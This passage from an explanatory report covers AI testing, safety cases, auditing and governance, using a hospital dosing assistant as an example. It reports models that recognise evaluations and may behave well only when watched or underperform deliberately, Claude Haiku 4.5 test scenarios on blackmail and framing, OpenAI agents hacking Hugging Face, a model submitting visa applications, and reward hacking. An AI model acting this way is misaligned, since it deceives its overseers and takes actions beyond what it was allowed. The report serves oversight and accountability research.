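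Extending the line predicts how dangerous the worst question will be in a much larger set. Of the misuse forecasts made from 900 questions for a set of 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all settings, about a third of the forecasts of the worst question's risk were too low. The method also assumes that real questions come from the same source as the test questions and that attackers don't adapt, so it doesn't remove the main weakness.

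Testers also have to decide when to stop. If they keep checking the results and stop as soon as the numbers look good, the usual 95% guarantee no longer holds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This limit stays valid under repeated checking, and testing ends when it drops below a level chosen in advance. In the simplest version, the inputs must again be independent and come from a single source.

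### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. This ability to distinguish tests from real use, called evaluation awareness, undermines the assumption that the two are alike. Even when test questions are realistic on average, a few small clues may be enough for the model to detect the test.

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had 12 models read 746 transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to come from a test than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and among each company's closed models, the newest did best. A similar 2025 study of nine models by Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83.

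Being able to recognise a test when asked doesn't mean that a model thinks about it unprompted. Other evidence suggests that some do:

- Li and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming.
- They also report that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of its training.
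- In October 2025 Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it recognised the tests, and Anthropic wrote that "we do not trust it to be representative", in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes.
- In 2026 Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*.

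*Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* points out that a model may notice it is being tested without saying so, which means that its written remarks give only a lower bound on how often it notices. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models it examined. The strongest evidence that this awareness affects behaviour comes from experiments cited by Li and colleagues, in which researchers suppressed or strengthened these internal signals and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

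The measurements can depend on which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues found that this accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, and all the judges found Claude's transcripts more like real use than other models'. Models also don't necessarily work out what a test is for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others recognised that the scheming tests were artificial but apparently didn't identify the exact behaviour the researchers were measuring.

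How much this undermines earlier conclusions depends on what the test was for. A model that solved a hard problem in a test without cheating can solve that problem. A low score is less informative, because a model that recognises a capability test may deliberately do badly. Tests of tendencies are affected most, because a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly only because it takes the scenario for fiction in which nobody could get hurt. Comparisons between generations are also less reliable, since a newer model may score better on safety partly because it is better at spotting tests.

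More trials won't necessarily help if the assistant can tell when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 270 of the hospital's 300 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 provide evidence about how it will behave on the wards, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. The hospital can't make this correction because it doesn't know which 30 they were. It could instead run the assistant silently alongside real work and compare its suggestions with what the doctors prescribed, which would give the assistant few clues that it is being tested.

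### A safety case for the assistant

Drawing a conclusion from a test result requires further reasoning. In some industries, a company that wants to run a dangerous system has to supply that reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) stresses that the conclusion must be about an outcome, so showing that the company ran the best available tests is not enough.

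Suppose the hospital decides that on its adult wards, at most one in a million of the assistant's suggestions may lead to a patient receiving more than double the right dose. The supplier offers this argument:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant suggests such an overdose at most 1% of the time | No overdoses in 300 cases drawn at random from the adult wards |
| A dose-limit program misses at most 1% of overdoses | It blocked all 300 overdoses that testers entered |
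| The pharmacist misses at most 1% of what remains | Pharmacists caught all 300 errors planted in a drill |

Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Each claim has 95% confidence, so all three hold with at least 85% confidence. The pharmacists may also have been unusually careful if they knew about the drill, since people recognise tests too.

The weakest step is the multiplication, which is valid only if the three checks fail independently. Suppose one patient record in 10,000 gives the weight in pounds but labels it as kilograms. The assistant calculates a dose 2.2 times too high. The program calculates its limit from the same weight and allows the dose, and the pharmacist, who sees the same record, notices nothing wrong. If half of these patients need a drug dosed by weight, there will be about 50 overdoses per million suggestions instead of one.

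All of the supplier's evidence was true, but 300 random cases had only a 3% chance of including a record with a wrong weight, and the testers entered their overdoses for patients whose weights were correct. More tests of the same kind would be a slow way to find the problem. A reviewer can find it by reading the argument and asking what the three checks have in common. The hospital could then have the program take the weight from a bed scale instead of the record.

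A safety case also has to state what counts as safe enough, which most entries in the agendas leave out. Stating a level doesn't make it the right one, and a supplier's argument can be persuasive even if it has a gap, so someone with no stake in the sale should look for the weak points.

### Searching for failures by simulation

In 2022, Yuan and colleagues proposed testing large models in simulation, because proofs were too difficult and trials in real settings could be dangerous. They set out three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the same tasks for systems such as self-driving cars and aircraft. According to *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), a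 good method for the third task can accomplish the other two in the process.

Simulation can be far more efficient than random testing because the testers can make trouble common and correct for it afterwards. This technique is called importance sampling:

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ over failed cases of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated cases, q(xᵢ) is the probability of case i in the simulation, and p(xᵢ) is its probability in real life.

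In the wrong-weight example, the testers simulate 1,000 patients and corrupt the weight in half of them, although this happens to only one real record in 10,000. Each corrupted case therefore counts for 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of them lead to an overdose that gets past the dose limit, and nothing else goes wrong, the estimate is 250/1,000 × 0.0002, or 50 in a million. Random testing would need 20,000 cases on average to produce one such overdose.

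The simulation gives a number that the safety case lacked, but only because somebody thought of corrupting the weights. An automatic search can help find failures that nobody thought to test, though *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that falsification methods tend to keep finding a single failure and leave the rest unexplored. For example, a search might repeatedly find failures caused by wrong weights and never find the misread abbreviation.

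The roadmap's proposal is also harder to carry out for a language model than for an aircraft, because engineers have reasonable models of wind but nobody has a comparable model of everything a doctor might type. The choice of p is therefore mostly guesswork. Jones and colleagues come closest to the third task, using a language model to write the questions, but they too have to assume that real users resemble the simulated ones. Attackers don't choose their inputs according to p, and the assistant may detect that a simulated patient is a test.

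Simulation therefore works best as evidence for one claim in a safety case, which specifies which probability matters and how low it has to be. The hospital would still have to audit its own records for wrong weights, because the simulator can't be used to check whether one in 10,000 is the right figure.

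## Accountability: who must answer for a model, and to whom

A supplier makes its safety case before anything has gone wrong. If the assistant harms a patient anyway, someone must explain what happened, and someone else must be able to act on the explanation. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

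In our hospital, the actor might be the supplier and the forum a medical regulator. The conduct might be the supplier's decision to sell the assistant for children's wards without testing it on children's notes. The regulator can't question the supplier properly unless it can demand the test records, and the supplier has little to fear unless the regulator can also act on what it finds. The assistant can't be the actor because, although it can produce a fluent explanation of its mistake, nobody can fine it or take away its licence.

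Several related words cover only part of this:

- **Transparency** means making information available. A supplier can publish its error rates and never have to answer a question about them.
- **Explainability** is how well people can understand why a model produced an output. It is a property of the model, whereas accountability concerns the people who built or used it.
- **Responsibility** means having a duty or having caused an outcome. An engineer who chose the training data is responsible for that choice even if nobody ever asks about it.
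- **Legal liability** is a duty in law to pay compensation or accept a penalty. It is one possible consequence among several, since a regulator can also withdraw its approval and a hospital can cancel a contract.

### What companies disclose

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. In the 2025 edition IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people were using their models. The researchers changed the indicators and the list of companies between editions, so part of the fall in the average after 2024 may not reflect any change in companies' behaviour.

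The index also counts what companies disclose, whether or not it is true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone can't justify trust in a leading developer, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway.

### Does accountability require an explainable model?

Yuan and colleagues used the word differently in their 2022 roadmap. For them accountability meant keeping a big model controllable, innovating responsibly and preventing abuse. These are aims for a developer, and the definition doesn't mention anyone to whom the developer must answer. One could also argue that nobody can hold a developer to account without measurable criteria and an explainable model. The argument would run roughly as follows:

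1. Nobody can judge a developer's conduct without criteria for what is good enough.
2. Unless the criteria are measurable, the judgement will be arbitrary.
3. Nobody can connect a harm to someone's conduct without knowing why the model behaved as it did.
4. Accountability therefore needs both measurable criteria and models that people can explain.

A forum needs criteria, but for AI it mostly lacks them. Brundage and colleagues report that no set of criteria for auditing leading AI systems is both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed. Existing laws mostly require a developer to have some kind of safety policy, so a company could pass an audit against its own vague policy.

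Accountability depends less on measurement than the argument implies. Whether a supplier tested its assistant on children's notes before selling it to a children's ward is a yes-or-no question, and courts decide whether a surgeon took reasonable care without calculating a score. Using a measure as a target can even do harm. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to optimise such a measure at the expense of what it was supposed to track.

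The main objection is to the third premise. People and organisations answer for their conduct, and records can reveal that conduct even when the model is opaque. Suppose nobody knows why the assistant recommended a tenfold dose, but the logs show that the supplier switched to a new model on Monday and skipped its own tests. The regulator can find the supplier at fault without understanding how the model works. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar 2021 proposal by Cobbe, Lee and Singh that organisations keep records of the whole process around automated decisions so that the decisions can be reviewed.

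Investigators already work partly in this way. METR examined the case in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, and is now investigating incidents involving Claude models. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR proposes to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

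But the records may show that everybody followed the rules. The tenfold dose could come from the developer's pretraining data, the supplier's fine-tuning or an outdated guideline in the hospital's store. An auditor who can't tell which may be unable to assign fault.

The auditor does need a cause, as this reply says, but it is often enough to know which component made the difference, without identifying a mechanism inside the network. The auditor can find that out by swapping components, much as Itzhak and colleagues swapped fine-tuning datasets. If the error disappears when the hospital restores last month's guidelines, the hospital owes an explanation. To run this kind of test, the auditor needs the earlier versions and a record of what changed and when.

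Swapping won't settle every case, because a failure that appears once in 10,000 runs is hard to reproduce and some failures come from a combination of components. An explanation of the model's internal workings would help in these cases, and would also help the supplier show that a repair had worked. Explainability therefore makes accountability easier, but a regulator can do a great deal without it if someone kept the records and will hand them over.

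### What an auditor would examine

Brundage and 47 co-authors, not all of whom endorse every claim, propose frontier AI audits as a way to get that access. In these audits, outsiders use non-public information to verify a leading developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Some co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the proposal.

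The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 latest entries in the public AI Incident Database. It covered all of them except those that involved narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. The researchers deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

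They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A developer's public chatbot may do well in an audit that doesn't examine an internal version with fewer safeguards. The developer may relax a filter the week after the audit. Strong protection for the public service is little use if thieves can copy the weights from a training server.

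The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
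| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some view of the models' internals; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, processes and decisions; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
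| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's account on trust. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is useful, but a hospital told only that a model "passed an audit" might assume the audit showed far more. Weaknesses in the tests an audit uses also weaken its conclusions.

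In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 with some investment, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027. The two highest levels require proof that the company has omitted nothing important, which is difficult when an employee could carry weights out of the building on a USB stick.

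Accounting for a developer's computing power can limit how large a hidden training run could have been. If its chips could have performed 10²⁷ operations in a year and its declared work explains 95% of them, any hidden run used at most 5 × 10²⁵. Whistleblower rewards are a cheaper way to look for hidden runs.

### Protecting the weights and the tests

Access creates a risk for both sides. The developer worries that an auditor will leak weights or trade secrets, and the auditor worries that the developer will see the test questions and train the next model on them. The protected hardware described earlier for guarding weights can, in principle, deal with both:

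1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that runs the tests and reports only certain results. Both inspect it.
2. The hardware proves to both of them that it is running this program, unaltered.
3. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the auditor supplies encrypted questions. Only the agreed program receives the keys.
4. The program runs the tests and releases the agreed results, such as a failure rate for each type of question.

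In one kind of audit, the auditor tests a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of this kind with OpenMined's PySyft software, involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

A developer could still cheat by submitting a safer model than the one it sells. The auditor therefore needs a way to check that the two match, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights that also appears in the production system. The method also works better for fixed questions than for red-teaming, in which a person must read each reply before deciding what to try next.

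For that kind of work, AI developers can borrow practical methods from other industries. Companies planning a merger already use "clean rooms", isolated environments in which a few vetted people can examine a rival's secrets. An AI developer can have auditors work on its premises, lend them monitored laptops, have them sign nondisclosure agreements and divide the most sensitive material among them. These measures probably protect secrets less well than cryptography would, but companies can use them now.

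### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Financial auditing has a long record of independence problems. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they audit, that audit firms keep consulting work separate, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between auditors and developers.

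Other professions treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that this limit is too strict for AI, because so few companies are at the frontier. Making payment independent of the result is not enough either, since an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of further work. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. They also want an official body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for accounting firms after Enron.

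Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and announces that a METR team has begun to receive access like an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to these publicly.

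Evaluators have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. By the January scheme, METR's access seems to exceed AAL-2 in some respects, but these exclusions keep it below AAL-3.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and Tom's Guide points out that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against this sort of tie in an open letter. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it could lose other business if it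 writes a damaging report.

### Six companies and a deadline

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

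The dates came later. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the following schedule, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls
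- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls

The companies' promise about the board committee is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January.

The accord leaves most of the difficult questions open. The National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, which methods to use or what to report, and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Stan adds that it sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, whether for three weeks of queries or for years of full access.

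In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assessments warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman would benefit from stricter rules about who may assess AI, but the warning follows from the accord's wording.

By Bovens's definition, the accord creates some accountability inside each company, because managers would have to explain themselves to directors who can question and ultimately replace them. The accord does much less for a hospital or a patient, who may never see the auditor's report and can't impose consequences if the company ignores it. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. For now, a hospital can at least ask its supplier who audited the underlying model, what the auditor could see, and what the auditor left out.

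### Reporting what went wrong

An audit can find problems before they do harm, and incident reporting lets others learn from the ones it missed. Airlines must report incidents, and Brundage and colleagues point to evidence from safety-critical industries that near-misses often give early warning of later failures. If a hospital's AI assistant states a dose ten times too high and a pharmacist catches the error, the hospital might tell its supplier, but other hospitals with the same assistant may never hear of the near-miss.

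Reporting of AI incidents is still patchy. Public databases can include only incidents that someone discloses. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A new federal AI task force is reviewing how companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It had 120 days from its creation in October 2026 to make its wider recommendations, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*.

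The task force has already acted on one case. According to a State Department spokesman in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. An aviation-style system should not depend on incidents being this conspicuous.

A reporting system also needs a way to decide which incidents matter most. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a severity score that combines the views of different groups, including the people affected. They acknowledge that researchers still have to test the score on documented failures, and that weighting the groups may hide differences in power between them.

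### A free model and a child's dose

Accountability is hardest to establish when no contract connects the parties. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model. A small firm fine-tunes it on doctors' notes about adults and posts the result online for free. An online pharmacy downloads this version, instructs it always to give a specific dose, and puts it in an app. A father asks the app how much fever medicine to give his baby, follows the answer, and the baby ends up in intensive care.

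Open weights make the investigation easier, because anyone can download both models and rerun the question without permission. Say an investigator puts 1,000 questions about children's doses to each version and counts the dangerous answers:

| | Without the pharmacy's instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 4 | 60 |

Neither change has much effect alone, but together they raise the number from 2 to 60. Perhaps the fine-tuned model usually told parents to ask a doctor, and the instruction stopped it from doing so. The investigator doesn't have to settle this to see that only the pharmacy had access to the whole combination. With a failure rate of 6%, a trial of 100 similar questions would have had a 99.8% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer.

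So the pharmacy has the most to answer for. The fine-tuner should answer for whether it told users that its data covered only adults. The developer couldn't see the app or recall the model, but it is fair to ask what it tested before release and whether it warned that fine-tuning can weaken safety training. If the original model had also given 60 dangerous answers, the developer would have much more to explain, though the pharmacy would still have failed to test its product.

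Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them to account. The new auditing schemes barely address it. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on closed models and set aside most of the questions about open weights, fine-tuners and deployers. They would treat the small firm as a developer only if it had significantly extended the model's capabilities. The White House accord covers six companies and does not apply to the pharmacy.

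Product liability law may reach further. A new European Union directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, so an amateur who posted the fine-tuned model would probably owe the father nothing. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable.

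The directive also lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The father would need evidence such as the chat log and the results of the rerun questions, but he wouldn't have to explain why the model failed. A court could also order the pharmacy to disclose its records.

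## Governance: rules and the technical means to apply them

A lawsuit helps the father only after his baby has been harmed. Governments also want rules that apply beforehand, so they have to decide which models to cover and how to check that developers comply.

### Two meanings of governance

Yuan and colleagues want governance to guide and supervise a model throughout its life. They describe a continuing process in which governments, developers, users and other groups settle their differences through both binding regulations and informal agreement. Its main purpose is to balance development with security, which they see as dependent on each other. In their view, developers should be free to run pilots in different fields as long as they respect a minimum level of safety, and governance methods should change as the technology does.

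Yuan and colleagues give the state a large role in this scheme. It would catalogue two classes of data, assess the risks and control transfers abroad. "Core data" bear on national security, the economy, people's livelihoods or major public interests, and "important data" would cause serious harm if leaked or altered. If a hospital's patient records fell into either class, its supplier could not simply send them to a foreign developer for fine-tuning.

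*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Technical AI governance supports those decisions by showing where a rule is needed, helping officials choose between rules, or making a rule enforceable. The term excludes work whose only purpose is to make a model safer.

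The two definitions treat computing power very differently. For Yuan and colleagues, governing it means designing new chips and reducing the energy that computing centres use. Reuel and colleagues want to measure it and verify what developers do with it, which assumes that developers may have reasons to withhold that information. Yuan and colleagues' 2022 definition covers more of what a country might want from AI but gives officials very little to check. The tools Reuel and colleagues describe in 2024 make checking easier, but they would work equally well for enforcing a bad rule. Reuel and colleagues themselves warn that hardware for monitoring chips could also help a government spy on people who use them legitimately.

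### The grid, and one problem from it

The technical agenda's grid of capacities and things to govern holds open problems such as these:

| | Data | Computing power | Models | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find harmful material in huge datasets | Tell what a cluster of chips is doing | Make evaluations reliable | Measure effects on users and society |
| Access | Let outsiders study data without exposing people | Share public computing power fairly | Give researchers enough access to closed models | Study users' logs privately |
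| Verification | Prove what a model learned from | Prove where a chip is and what it ran | Prove that a model has a claimed property | Prove that the audited model is the one in service |
| Security | Stop people extracting training data | Make hardware resist tampering | Prevent theft | Detect attacks |

The other two capacities, turning principles into procedures and monitoring how AI spreads, cut across all four columns.

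The location of chips is a good problem to work through because the rule already exists and the tool doesn't. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but Reuel and colleagues reported in 2024 that smuggling them was straightforward and that nobody could tell where a chip was after it had left the country. One proposal uses the time that a signal takes to travel:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip.
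2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures the round-trip time, t.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip's distance d from the server obeys

d ≤ 300 × t / 2 (in kilometres, with t in milliseconds)

A reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 km of the server. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip look further away, but can't make it look nearer. A server in Singapore could therefore rule out Beijing if the reply arrived in less than 30 milliseconds, the minimum time for a reply from there. It could not distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in the Malaysian city just across the strait.

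The key is the weak point, because if smugglers can copy it out of the chip, an ordinary computer in Singapore can answer while the chip works somewhere else. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it over the internet. The law would have to specify what happens when a chip never answers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates location partly from such delays, so the idea is no longer only theoretical. But the software is optional, and a smuggler would presumably not install it.

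### A worry turned into a number

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which duties apply to a model. It is the clearest example of turning the vague concern that very capable models may be dangerous into a binding rule.

For most large language models, a simple formula gives the training computation C:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

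6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, takes less computation to train than the model above if both use the same data.

| Rule | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model |
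| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report about each new model. One with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |

The 70-billion-parameter model falls below both thresholds. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on the same data takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so it has extra duties in Europe but none under the Californian law. A model trained on those data would need about 1.1 trillion active parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁶ as the threshold for reporting to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

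The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. Nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous or wait for test results, and most universities and small companies are exempt without having to prove anything.

C's weakness is that it measures effort rather than harm. Suppose our hospital's supplier fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of clinical notes. This takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.007% of the original training computation. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. The supplier uses far less, yet fine-tuning on this scale can weaken a model's safety training.

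### Most Claude models fall under 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

The figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have used more. Even so, a Californian threshold meant for the most powerful models evidently misses some of them.

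Unless developers keep making their training runs larger, a fixed compute threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant for, mainly because algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at first would need 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, barely above the European threshold, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three.

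Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for a lower compute threshold the same day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic regarded 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though a company that already has many compliance staff would also find the rules less of a burden.

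Lowering the threshold is a sensible fix but probably a temporary one. A more durable provision in Europe's law lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it.

### A request for tools to slow down

The argument about thresholds reflects a larger worry that AI may soon do much of the research that produces better AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They saw a real risk that AI abilities would advance faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance measures that could "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated.

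The letter's signatories include Kaplan, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the letter appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

The open letter from frontier lab employees calls for the ability to pace AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi points out that this let people sign even if they doubted that the time to slow down had come. The letter is in effect a very short research agenda, and like many agendas it names no measure, method or level. It leaves open what one would monitor in order to pace the frontier.

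### Loss, abilities and the speed of research

Pachocki proposed an answer in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it)

T is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower L means better predictions. Developers would agree on a series of limits for L, and would not cross a limit until they had reached the milestone set for it in understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike C, L reflects better algorithms, at least those that improve pretraining.

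Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The largest is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and can greatly raise a model's abilities without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

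| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores.

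Losses are also hard to compare between developers. As thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and on what data it uses. A model that uses longer tokens has more to predict at each step, so its loss per token can be higher even if it predicts the whole text equally well. An agreement would need one shared test text and one unit, such as loss per character, and developers would have to keep the text out of their training data.

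Rules could instead depend on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If the model greatly raises their success rate, the developer must add safeguards or stop. The test result is much more closely related to the harm than C or L is, but it arrives only after training and is only as reliable as the test. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, judged in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role people expected of them. Models that recognise when they are being tested have made the problem worse.

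A further option is to track how far AI has taken over research. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes three measures that Anthropic published in September:

- The share of AI research and development that Claude leads, which was 26% in August.
- How well the company supervises its agents. Its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.
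- The share of research computing power that goes to safety, which was 6% in one week of July.

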